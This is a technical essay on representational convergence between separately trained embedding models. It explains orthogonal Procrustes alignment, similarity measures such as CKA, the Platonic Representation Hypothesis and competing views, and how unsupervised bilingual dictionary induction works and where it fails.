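# When Representational Convergence Fails Across Dissimilar Training Distributions

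## What it means for two models to share a geometry

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to arrange the same inputs in similar geometric patterns. A network turns each word, sentence or image into a list of numbers. Researchers treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point and study how the points lie relative to one another. Two networks that share neither training data nor parameters often arrange their points in similar ways, for example with words for animals in one region and words for vehicles in another. Some researchers infer that many kinds of learners converge on the same representation of the world.

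That inference is least secure when the networks' training differs sharply. The central case is bilingual dictionary induction, finding word translations by lining up two languages' sets of points. Researchers have tried to do this using only the shapes of the two sets, with no known translations. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested one such method, which found a correct Spanish word for 82 per cent of the English test words and a correct Finnish word for fewer than one in a thousand. The implications of such a failure depend on what two models have in common when they share a geometry.

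### Words as points

An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, sentence or image, and all of a model's embeddings together make up its embedding space. The idea behind word embeddings is older than the neural networks that now produce them. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, traces it to 1950s linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth, who proposed that words occurring in the same contexts tend to have similar meanings. If they are right, a program that records the contexts of words well enough will also record some of their meaning.

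The best-known program of this kind is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and others at Google published in 2013. In its skip-gram version every word has two vectors, v for when it stands at the centre of a stretch of text and u for when it appears as a neighbour. The program moves through the corpus word by word and looks at, say, the five words on either side. It models the probability of seeing the neighbour c near the word w as

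p(c | w) = exp(u(c)·v(w)) / Σ exp(u(c′)·v(w)),

where the dot is the inner product and the sum runs over every word c′ in the vocabulary. It then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the neighbours it actually saw become more probable. In practice it approximates the sum with a few randomly drawn words, because computing it in full is too slow. *School* and *university* have many neighbours in common, so training pushes their v vectors towards each other. At the end the program discards the u vectors and keeps the v vectors, often with 300 numbers each, as the embeddings.

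This process uses only information about which words occur near each other. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) restates Levy and Goldberg's result that skip-gram implicitly factorises a table whose entry for words i and j is log [p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))], the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. An embedding space is therefore a compressed record of one corpus's co-occurrence statistics. Two corpora with similar statistics should produce similar spaces, but when the statistics differ, the method has no other information that could make the spaces agree.

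The usual measure of closeness within a space is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

### Why raw coordinates mean nothing across models

Skip-gram training does not fix the orientation of the vector space. The formula contains the vectors only through inner products, which rotation preserves, so rotating every u and every v together leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The orientation of each run depends on its random starting values and random sampling. *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014) notes that even two runs on identical data can give words the same nearest neighbours but different coordinates. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, compare this to two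 cartographers who each draw England without a compass. Both maps are correct, but one is rotated by an unknown angle relative to the other.

Rotations and reflections are orthogonal maps, which preserve all distances and angles, so the pattern of distances can survive from one model to the next while the coordinates do not. This argument is incomplete, however, because the inner products between u and v would also survive if one stretched all the v vectors along some direction and shrank the u vectors to compensate. That stretch would change the angles among the embeddings. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give a reason to expect stable angles anyway. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which networks learn, is not biased toward any rotation if the starting weights are not, but it is sensitive to stretching.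 The paper also reports that networks with different random starts develop similar directions of greatest variation, which largely determine the distances between examples.

Orientation makes a large difference. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) took language models each trained on only one language and searched one model's embeddings for the translation of a sentence embedded by another. With raw coordinates they found it 0.2 per cent of the time. A single rotation raised that to 88.7 per cent, averaged over 36 language pairs.

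### A worked example

Take four words in an invented English space and an invented Spanish one, with two dimensions each. All the vectors have length 1.

| English | Coordinates | Spanish | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | gato | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.8, 0.6) | perro | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (−0.6, 0.8) | coche | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| bus | (−0.8, 0.6) | autobús | (−0.28, −0.96) |

Comparing coordinates across the two languages is misleading, because *car* has the same coordinates as *perro*, the Spanish word for dog. Comparing the cosines between words within each language gives a different result.

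| Pair | Cosine in English | Cosine in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| cat–car | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| dog–car | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| cat–bus | −0.80 | −0.96 |
| dog–bus | −0.28 | −0.60 |
| car–bus | 0.96 | 0.80 |

The three pairs that don't include *bus* agree perfectly, and a quarter turn anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), maps *cat*, *dog* and *car* exactly onto their translations. The same turn puts *bus* slightly out of place, at (−0.6, −0.8). Its cosine there is 0.94 with *autobús* and 0.96 with *coche*, so a search for the nearest Spanish word returns *coche* ("car"). Even at best, the patterns in real pairs of languages match only roughly, and some words land closest to the wrong translation.

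### Finding the rotation from known pairs

Mikolov, Le and Sutskever first applied the idea to English and Spanish in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*. They plotted the words for a few numbers and animals, rotated the plots by hand until they looked alike, and concluded that a linear map might translate the rest of the vocabulary. They fitted one on 5,000 word pairs from Google Translate, and its top answer was the right Spanish word for 33 per cent of the next 1,000 English words.

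A linear map between two languages' word vectors can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, but Smith and colleagues argue that it should not stretch or skew. They reason that if W maps English vectors to Spanish, its transpose Wᵀ should map Spanish vectors back to English, and a round trip should return every word to its starting point. This requires WᵀW = I, so W must be orthogonal. On their English–Italian test, restricting the map to be orthogonal raised the share of correct top answers from 34 to 37 per cent, and from 25 to 32 per cent in the reverse direction.

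The best orthogonal map for a set of known pairs has an exact solution, which *IsoVec* (2022) credits to Schönemann in 1966. Start from a seed dictionary, a small list of known translation pairs. Put the vectors of the source words in the rows of a matrix X and those of their translations, in the same order, in the rows of Y. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to choose W so as to

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I,

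where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Since W changes no lengths, the expression expands to ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(WᵀXᵀY), in which tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on W, so the task is to make that trace as large as possible. Singular value decomposition factors XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals tr(ΣZ), where Z = VᵀWᵀU is again orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the trace cannot exceed the sum of the entries of Σ, and it reaches that sum when Z is the identity. Hence

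W = UVᵀ.

With *cat*, *dog* and *car* as the seed dictionary, XᵀY has the rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0). U is the identity, Σ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and Vᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so UVᵀ is the quarter turn.

The same procedure also works within one language. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, used it to align word embeddings from successive decades, so that any remaining shift in a word's position could be treated as a change in its meaning.

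### Four measures and what each ignores

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models without fitting a map at all. Give both models the same n inputs, put the embeddings in the rows of X and Y, and subtract the mean from each column. The table XXᵀ then holds the similarity of every input to every other according to one model, and YYᵀ holds the same for the other. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each table read as one long vector, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it. For plain inner products this works out as

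CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

CKA runs from 0 to 1 and can compare embeddings of different lengths. By design, rotating the embeddings or rescaling them uniformly does not change the score. Kornblith and colleagues rejected a score that stays the same under every invertible linear map, because they proved that such a score cannot tell representations apart once the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. CKA weights each direction by its share of the variance, so disagreement along directions in which the embeddings vary little has little effect on the score. In the worked example, CKA over the four words is 0.99 even though "bus" is misplaced.

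Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap compares only nearby points. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models, averaged over all inputs. Huh and colleagues typically used k = 10 with about a thousand inputs. The measure ignores the order of the neighbours, how near they are, and everything beyond the k nearest. Huh and colleagues regard the last omission as a merit, because the precise similarity of an orange to Bill Gates may not matter. In the example, each word has the same nearest neighbour in both languages, *cat* with *dog* and *car* with *bus*, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1, the maximum.

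Precision at 1 (P@1) is the share of queries for which a map's top-ranked translation is correct according to a reference dictionary. Any other answer counts as an error, whether it is an unrelated word, a near miss or a valid translation that the dictionary lacks. In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) checked the largest collection of test dictionaries by hand. When they allowed for valid translations missing from the English to Bulgarian dictionary, one system's lead over another shrank from 6.7 percentage points to 0.1. About a quarter of the test words were proper nouns, which have little meaning to translate. A map with a P@1 of 40 per cent may therefore be considerably better than its score suggests, and small differences between systems are not very reliable.

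Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit when the correct answer is not ranked first. *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT* (2020) writes it as (1/n) Σ 1/rank(yᵢ), the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer. A perfect score is 1, while a correct answer in second place scores 0.5 and one in tenth place 0.1. MRR depends on the same reference dictionary, so gaps in the dictionary affect it too, and it ignores how close the correct answer's score was to those ranked above it. In the example, *bus* is the only word outside the seed dictionary, so it is the only fair test. P@1 is 0 and MRR is 0.5, although CKA is 0.99 for the same two spaces.

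### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that two models share a geometry may mean that their spaces agree on items already known to match. CKA and neighbour overlap measure this agreement, and both need the matches as input, so row 17 of X and row 17 of Y must represent the same item. Zhou and colleagues measured an average CKA of 0.78 between models of different languages on translated sentences. It fell to 0.17 when they shuffled the sentences so that the rows no longer corresponded.

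The claim that a simple map carries one space onto the other goes further than the claim that their inner products are similar. If the two tables of inner products matched exactly, an orthogonal map between the spaces would have to exist. Real tables match only roughly, and a high CKA doesn't establish how well any particular map will fit. The restriction to simple maps matters because an unrestricted linear map on 300 dimensions can fit 300 pairs perfectly even if the words are matched at random, provided the source vectors are linearly independent. The evidence therefore has to come from pairs that weren't used in the fitting. The assumption that the two spaces are close enough in shape for a simple map to work is called approximate isomorphism, and there is no agreed threshold for how close they must be. Søgaard and colleagues drew ten random samples of frequent English nouns, linked each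 noun to its nearest neighbour, and did the same with the Spanish translations. The two networks of links were identical in only one sample, even though translation by mapping works well between English and Spanish.

The strongest claim is that the map can be found without any known matches. Paired alignment fits a map from known pairs, while unpaired alignment uses only the shapes of the two spaces. Even if a perfect map exists, unpaired alignment may be unable to recover it. Suppose each language has three words at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The spaces have exactly the same shape and a rotation maps one onto the other, but all six ways of matching the corners fit equally well, so the geometry cannot identify the correct one. Irregular shapes avoid this problem, though an algorithm can still fail to find the best fit among a vast number of poor ones. An unpaired method's failure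 therefore does not by itself refute either of the weaker claims. Søgaard and colleagues, for example, obtained 28 per cent P@1 for English and Finnish once they supplied identically spelled words as a seed dictionary. Success is more informative, because a map that finds correct translations from shape alone is evidence for all three claims.

### How training can differ

Huh and colleagues state their hypothesis for networks "trained with different objectives on different data and modalities", which are the three ways two models' training can differ.

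The training corpora may differ in language, size, or domain, which is the subject matter and style of the text. Early work on dictionary induction already took domain into account. Søgaard and colleagues quote Barone's 2016 hypothesis that embeddings should match if languages "convey thematically similar information in similar contexts". Wikipedia comes close to meeting that condition because its editions cover many of the same topics, whereas medical documents in one language and parliamentary debates in another do not meet it.

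A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images or sound. Comparing models across modalities requires paired inputs. Huh and colleagues use pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, so each row stands for a picture in one model and its caption in the other. Some information may exist in only one modality. As they point out, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

The training objective is the quantity a model is trained to optimise. A language model is trained to predict the next word, while an image model may be trained to name the object in a photograph, fill in hidden patches, or recognise that two crops come from the same picture. The objective affects which differences between inputs are worth representing. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs gains nothing by recording the colour of the sofa the animal is sitting on.

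Few comparisons vary only one of these. An image classifier and a language model differ in all three, and Wikipedias in two languages differ in more than language. Søgaard and colleagues used 363 million words of Spanish text but only 12 million of Finnish, so they had to repeat the Finnish experiment on a much larger corpus to rule out a shortage of text as the explanation.

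## The main views on how far convergence extends

Researchers disagree about how much geometry two models' representations share when the models are trained on different data. Some expect all sufficiently capable models to converge on the same geometry, while others expect each kind of input to produce a different one.

### Languages used for similar purposes

Miceli Barone (2016), in *Towards cross-lingual distributed representations without parallel text trained with adversarial autoencoders*, set out the hypothesis that Søgaard and colleagues later quoted. He pictures each language as a random process that produces vectors, roughly meanings, and then encodes them as words. If people use two languages to convey similar themes in similar contexts, he expects the two processes to be approximately isomorphic. He also expects that a program could in principle learn the correspondence from ordinary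 text in each language, without translations.

Miceli Barone bases his view on human speakers. Young children who grow up with two languages encounter few explicit translations, yet multilingual speakers can translate between all their languages. He infers that the brain either uses one set of concepts for every language or keeps separate representations that are nearly isomorphic. Only the second case would resemble two embedding spaces trained separately. In the first, a single learner has acquired both languages, and its success is weak evidence about two learners with nothing in common. Children also see what people are talking about, which he acknowledges is a distant and noisy source of alignment, and a program that reads only text lacks this source.

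The conjecture is limited to corpora that are thematically similar "in a general sense", and it does not mention images or differences in training objective.

### One model of reality behind all data

Huh and colleagues make a much broader claim, that networks with different data, modalities and objectives "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". This model would represent the joint distribution of events in the world, meaning which events happen and which tend to happen together. Their hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside, with models as the prisoners and text and images as the shadows. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, explains the alignment of language and vision models by saying that "they're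 both shadows of the same world".

Differences in training are central to this claim. Two models trained on the same data might become more alike only because both get better at capturing that dataset's quirks. Convergence between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they represent something beyond the data, and convergence between text and image models is better evidence still.

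Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, separate two readings of the hypothesis. The modest reading is that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. The metaphysical reading is that they recover the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores alone cannot support the metaphysical reading. An internal state that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, so finding a similar state in another model does not settle whether either state represents dogs. The disputes about languages and captions concern only the modest reading.

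One of the three reasons Huh and colleagues give for expecting convergence is the multitask scaling hypothesis. Every training example and task constrains the model, and fewer representations can serve a thousand tasks than ten. Next-word prediction counts as many tasks because different sentences require different knowledge. The set of adequate representations therefore shrinks as tasks are added, but two models trained on different tasks may not be left with the same set. Huh and colleagues rely on scale to address this, expecting only a very small set to remain when the data are as broad as the whole internet and all scientific measurements.

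The capacity hypothesis is that bigger models are more likely to find the best representation. Two small models may both be unable to express it and learn different approximations, while two large ones can both learn it. The argument assumes that a single best representation exists and, when the training objectives differ, that they have similar optima. The assumption about optima is part of what critics dispute.

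Models that give identical outputs could still compute them in different ways, and a large network can implement many needlessly complicated ones. The simplicity bias hypothesis is meant to rule these out. Deep networks tend towards simple solutions even when training doesn't explicitly favour them, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

### A world in which convergence is exact

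Huh and colleagues also work out an idealised case mathematically. The world is a sequence of discrete events from an unknown distribution. A modality is a fixed function that turns each event into an observation, such as an image or a word, and it is one-to-one, so different events never look the same. The learner receives pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and some from unrelated ones, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. Its ideal embeddings f satisfy

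f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is the same quantity that skip-gram implicitly factorises. If the world is smooth enough in a technical sense, some set of embeddings satisfies the equation exactly.

Relabelling events one-to-one changes no probabilities. A learner that sees only images and a learner that sees only text therefore arrive at the same PMI for every pair of events, and their inner products differ at most by a constant. That constant cancels in the distances, because

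‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2 f(a)·f(b).

All distances agree, so a rotation or reflection, together with a shift, carries one space exactly onto the other.

The one-to-one condition is hard to meet even for two languages. English has separate words for fingers and toes, while Spanish *dedo* covers both. Suppose fingers and toes come up equally often, and *ring* occurs near *finger* four times as often as chance and near *toe* half as often as chance. With natural logarithms, the PMIs are 1.39 and −0.69. In a Spanish corpus about the same events, *dedo* occurs near the word for ring 2.25 times as often as chance, a PMI of 0.81. This matches neither English PMI, so the two spaces cannot have exactly the same shape, however much text the models are trained on.

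Huh and colleagues concede that their mathematical argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". As a starting point for a more careful hypothesis, they suggest that two models align only up to a cap that depends on each model's capacity and on the mutual information between the inputs, which measures how much one input reveals about the other. They leave open whether this cap matters in practice.

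"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also concedes that a system that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, because a narrow task often permits shortcuts that ignore most of reality. The paper adds that robotics does not yet show the same level of convergence. Some of the convergence elsewhere, it acknowledges, may come from the people who build the models, since they often aim for human-like behaviour and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

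### Translation without paired data

Huh and colleagues mention that convergence could help people find mappings between domains without paired examples. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) develop this possibility into the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They propose that networks with the same objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge to a universal space, and that a program can learn to translate between their representations without matching pairs.

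The hypothesis is stronger than the original because it adds that the shared structure is recoverable, which does not follow from its existence, as the example of the equilateral triangles showed. It is also narrower because it leaves out differences in modality and objective, which Huh and colleagues include. In the problem they study, Jha and colleagues also assume that both models embed text and that the language is known, for instance English. It is therefore unclear whether "different data" extends to different languages, and whether the failure on English and Finnish counts against their hypothesis.

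Jha and colleagues argue that meaning is a property of the text, so different embeddings of the same text should encode the same meaning. This is a good reason to expect two models to contain similar information, but a weaker reason to expect them to arrange it similarly, because two libraries can hold the same books and shelve them differently. Most of the support for the hypothesis therefore has to come from successful translation between embedding spaces, which they attempt with a program called vec2vec.

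### Shared neighbours without shared distances

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, apply the original claim just as broadly but argue for a weaker kind of similarity. Their Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that networks with different objectives, data and modalities converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships". Their representations come to match in which inputs are near each other, but not in how far apart the inputs are. When the researchers corrected similarity scores for chance agreement, global measures such as CKA largely stopped rising with model size, but neighbour overlap still rose.

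Two models can give every item the same neighbours but place them at very different distances. For example, four items might lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one model and at 0, 1, 10 and 100 in another. Every item ranks the other three in the same order of closeness in both models, so neighbour overlap is perfect for any k. Yet no rotation, even combined with a uniform rescaling, maps one set of points onto the other. If Gröger and colleagues are right, two models may have closely matching neighbours while an orthogonal map between them works poorly.

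Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the converse does not hold. Their hypothesis is therefore easier to satisfy, and evidence for it is compatible with full convergence. They have no explanation for why only neighbourhoods should converge, and they call this the key open question.

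*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison mixes up two distinctions. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper proposes a global measure that ignores distances by comparing the two models' minimum spanning trees (the shortest set of links that joins all the points into one network). On this view, models converge on which items are related, both locally and across the whole space, and much less on exact distances.

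### A representation for each modality

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that text and image models are converging on the same representation. They borrow *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, such as a tick's world of thermal gradients or a bat's world of echoes. Koepke and colleagues hold that the Umwelten of text and image models share broad categories but organise the detail within each one differently.

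One of their reasons is that images and text do not correspond one-to-one, since many captions can fit a single picture and vice versa. Text only partly captures an image's spatial layout and texture, but it can express negation and abstraction. Alexei Efros, one of the paper's authors, told Quanta Magazine that there is a reason people visit an art museum "instead of just reading the catalog". Writing out every pixel value as text would force a correspondence, but it would discard the structure that makes each modality useful.

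They also argue that two good models can organise the same material differently. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model may pick another car in the same pose as the nearest neighbour. A language model given the caption may pick a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Both choices are sensible, and the models can disagree even if neither lacks information. This goes beyond the limit that Huh and colleagues concede, because giving both models the same information would not necessarily bring them together.

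In the first version of their paper, Koepke and colleagues wrote that models of different modalities may learn equally rich representations, "just not the same one". The revised version more cautiously concludes that the representations share coarse structure, but finds no evidence that they converge to a shared representation.

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, extend the idea from modalities to all the conditions under which a system learns. They attribute alignment between two systems to overlap in their constraints, including data, objectives, architecture and senses. A network trained to recognise dog breeds and one trained to find tumours detect different features, and neither is a worse model of the world. Bosch and colleagues apply this reasoning to languages, and say that each language requires representations specific to its grammar,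 sounds and conceptual distinctions.

Their account and the Platonic one predict different kinds of mismatch. If there is one best representation, departures from it should look like errors peculiar to each model. If training conditions produce different but equally good solutions, the mismatches should be systematic, with similarly trained models differing from the rest in similar ways. Their account is hard to test unless someone measures the constraints independently, because it can attribute any match to shared constraints and any mismatch to different ones. Bosch and colleagues also allow that some features may be universal. For example, touch, vision and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle.

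### Where the views part

The table compares what each view leads one to expect when training differs.

| View | Different corpora | Different modalities | Different objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miceli Barone | Similar shapes if the themes are similar | No claim | No claim |
| Huh and colleagues | Growing agreement with scale | Growing agreement, up to a cap | Growing agreement if both models serve many tasks |
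| Jha and colleagues | Translation possible without pairs | Hopeful, but outside the hypothesis | No claim |
| Gröger and colleagues | Shared neighbours only | Shared neighbours only | Shared neighbours only |
| Koepke and colleagues | Not their main subject | Shared categories, different detail | Not their main subject |
| Bosch and colleagues | Agreement where the data overlap | Agreement where the senses overlap | Agreement where the goals overlap |

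An unpaired method may fail because the spaces are too different or because the search misses a mapping that exists. Jha and colleagues call their results a lower bound and expect better algorithms to raise it. On this view, a failure mainly reflects the current method, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute because a better method might always be found. Miceli Barone was less confident about his own weak early results. He could not tell whether his model needed improvement or had reached "a fundamental limit", and he thought the question was most pressing for languages from different families. A seed dictionary helps distinguish the two explanations, because a map fitted from one can succeed where an unpaired search fails, as partly happened for English and Finnish.

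Researchers also disagree about which differences in training matter. On Miceli Barone's view, matching the themes of two corpora should restore much of the alignment. If Bosch and colleagues are right, some mismatch should remain between languages even when the corpora cover identical topics. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) attributes the convergence that remains between language models after training to shared architecture and data statistics. If so, agreement should weaken as the architectures and data become less alike.

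Part of the dispute is about measurement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks tests of similarity by strength, where one test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Huh and colleagues derive agreement on all distances, the strongest test, for their idealised learners, but their main experimental measure is neighbour overlap, which ranks near the bottom. Two models can pass the weak test and fail the strong one, so apparently opposed conclusions may both be correct. Shi and colleagues also regard global convergence as an open question, because correcting for chance can remove a trend. Koepke and colleagues dispute calling neighbour overlap "local", because ten neighbours out of about a thousand inputs are 1 per cent of the collection, which they consider a test of broad categories.

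Researchers also disagree about whether scale will close the gap. Huh and colleagues expect agreement between models to keep growing, although the highest overlap they report between language and vision models is only 0.16 out of 1, and they do not know whether the rest is noise or a real difference. Bosch and colleagues doubt that scale would be enough, arguing that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations. If limited capability explains the gap, agreement should rise as models improve. If missing information explains it, richer inputs will help but larger models will not help much. If the modalities organise the same information differently, a gap should remain even with strong models and detailed captions.

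## How a dictionary is induced without translations, and where it fails

Bilingual dictionary induction without a seed dictionary tests the strongest claim about shared geometry, that one can recover the map between two spaces from their shapes alone. The two best-known methods make a rough first guess from the overall shape of the spaces, then improve it by repeated Procrustes fitting. The fitting can succeed from a very poor guess, but not from a random one.

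### Laying one cloud of points over another

Søgaard and colleagues tested the method from *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017). The method starts with fastText vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia, with 300 numbers per word. FastText is a variant of skip-gram that also learns vectors for short strings of letters, so *school* and *schools* share part of their representation. Conneau and colleagues kept the 200,000 most frequent words in each language.

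They want a map W that lays the cloud of English points over the cloud of Spanish ones. To judge the overlap they train a second network, the discriminator, which receives a vector and estimates the probability that it is a mapped English word and not a Spanish one. Writing Wx for the mapped vector of an English word x, and y for the vector of a Spanish word, the discriminator's training minimises

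−(1/n) Σ log P(English | Wxᵢ) − (1/m) Σ log P(Spanish | yⱼ),

where n and m are the numbers of English and Spanish words. The training of W minimises the same expression with the two labels swapped, so it favours any change to W that leads the discriminator to mistake mapped English words for Spanish ones. The two networks take turns, a small batch of words at a time. Researchers call this adversarial training. If the clouds came to overlap exactly, the discriminator could do no better than guess.

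To also keep the map close to a rotation, Conneau and colleagues replace W with (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W after each update, where β is 0.01. An orthogonal W satisfies WWᵀ = I, so the step leaves it unchanged. If W stretches a direction by a factor s, the step changes that factor to (1 + β)s − βs³, which lowers 1.1 to about 1.098 and raises 0.9 to about 0.902. Repeated steps keep all the factors near 1.

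This procedure uses no information about which word each vector represents. A rotation that maps animals onto vehicles might make the two languages almost as hard for the discriminator to tell apart as the correct rotation does, so training could settle on it. Conneau and colleagues also tried using coarser information about shape, matching only the amount of variance in each direction, but this failed.

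When the adversarial stage goes well, W maps common words roughly correctly. Conneau and colleagues then use it to build a dictionary from the most frequent words, keeping a pair only if each word is the other's nearest neighbour after mapping. They solve the orthogonal Procrustes problem for these pairs, as one would with a seed dictionary compiled by people. The new map gives a better dictionary, and the cycle can repeat, although further rounds usually added less than one percentage point.

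Without translations to check against, inducing a dictionary requires another way to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. "Word Translation Without Parallel Data" translates the 10,000 most frequent source words and averages the cosine similarity between each word and its supposed translation. In the paper's experiments, this average rose and fell with the true accuracy.

### Correcting for hubs

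In a space with hundreds of dimensions, some vectors are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while some are nobody's neighbour. Researchers call the popular ones hubs. A hub can become the top-ranked translation of dozens of unrelated words. Conneau and colleagues correct for this with cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which replaces the cosine with

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y).

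Here r(Wx) is the average cosine between the mapped source word and its K nearest target words, and r(y) is the average cosine between the target word and its K nearest mapped source words, with K set to 10. A target word in a crowded region has a high r(y), which lowers its score with every source word.

The correction fixes the mistake in the four-word example, where the quarter turn left *bus* slightly closer to *coche* (0.96) than to *autobús* (0.936). With K = 1, r for *bus* is 0.96, its similarity to *coche*. The mapped English word *car* coincides with *coche*, so r for *coche* is 1. The nearest mapped word to *autobús* is *bus*, so r for *autobús* is 0.936. The score for *coche* is therefore 1.92 − 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, and the score for *autobús* is 1.872 − 0.96 − 0.936 = −0.024. The correct translation now ranks first because the closer match between *coche* and *car* lowers the score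 for *coche*.

For English to Spanish, the adversarial map alone gave a P@1 of 69.8 per cent with plain cosine similarity and 75.7 per cent with CSLS. Refinement raised the CSLS score to 81.7 per cent.

### Matching words by their similarity profiles

*A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2018) describes VecMap, a program that makes the first guess without a discriminator. If the English and Spanish spaces had exactly the same shape, putting the rows and columns of the Spanish table of word similarities in the right order would make it equal the English table, and that order would be the dictionary. Trying every order is impractical, since even ten words can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

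VecMap instead sorts the numbers within each row from largest to smallest. The sorted row no longer shows which words the similarities belong to, only how many close, middling and remote neighbours the word has, so it can be compared across languages. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of *two* and the German *zwei*. *Zwei* should be about as similar to *drei* ("three") and *Katze* ("cat") as *two* is to *three* and *cat*, so their sorted rows should look alike. VecMap computes sorted rows for the 4,000 most frequent words of each language and pairs the words whose rows match best.

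Sorting discards a lot of information. In the invented Spanish space of the worked example, *gato* (cat) and *autobús* (bus) have the same profile (1, 0.80, −0.60, −0.96), so this method could not tell them apart. Profiles over thousands of words are more distinctive, but for English and Italian the first dictionary was still only 0.52 per cent correct, though this was better than chance. The resulting map gave true translations an average cosine of 0.11, compared with 0.01 for a random map and 0.58 for the best map from known pairs.

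A self-learning loop then improves this initial dictionary. VecMap fits orthogonal maps to the current dictionary, uses them to find each word's nearest neighbour in the other language, makes those pairs the new dictionary, and repeats. The loop always converges, but it may converge on a set of wrong translations that fit one another better than any slightly different set does. To reduce this risk, Artetxe and colleagues have the program initially ignore a random 90 per cent of the possible word pairs in each round, and double the share it keeps whenever progress stalls. The program also uses CSLS, considers only the 20,000 most frequent words, and builds the dictionary in both directions so that a few target words are not matched with many source words.

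Artetxe and colleagues removed these components one at a time on four language pairs. Accuracy fell to practically zero on all four when they replaced the profiles with a random start, and also when they removed CSLS. Removing the random omissions made no difference for English paired with Italian, German or Spanish, but the method needed them for English and Finnish.

### The early success

Conneau and colleagues tested 1,500 words in each direction, with 200,000 candidate translations for each. The top-ranked candidate was correct (P@1) for 82.3 per cent of words from English to French and 74.0 per cent from English to German. For Spanish, the method slightly outperformed a map learned from 5,000 known word pairs. They also reported that it "works very well also for distant language pairs", naming English–Russian and English–Chinese, where it scored 44.0 and 32.5 per cent. It scored 28.2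 per cent for English to Esperanto.

The dictionary gets only 32.5 per cent of Chinese words right, so "very well" is a generous description of its performance. The result is still impressive as evidence about geometry, because a random guess would be right about once in 200,000 attempts and the method had no shared alphabet to exploit.

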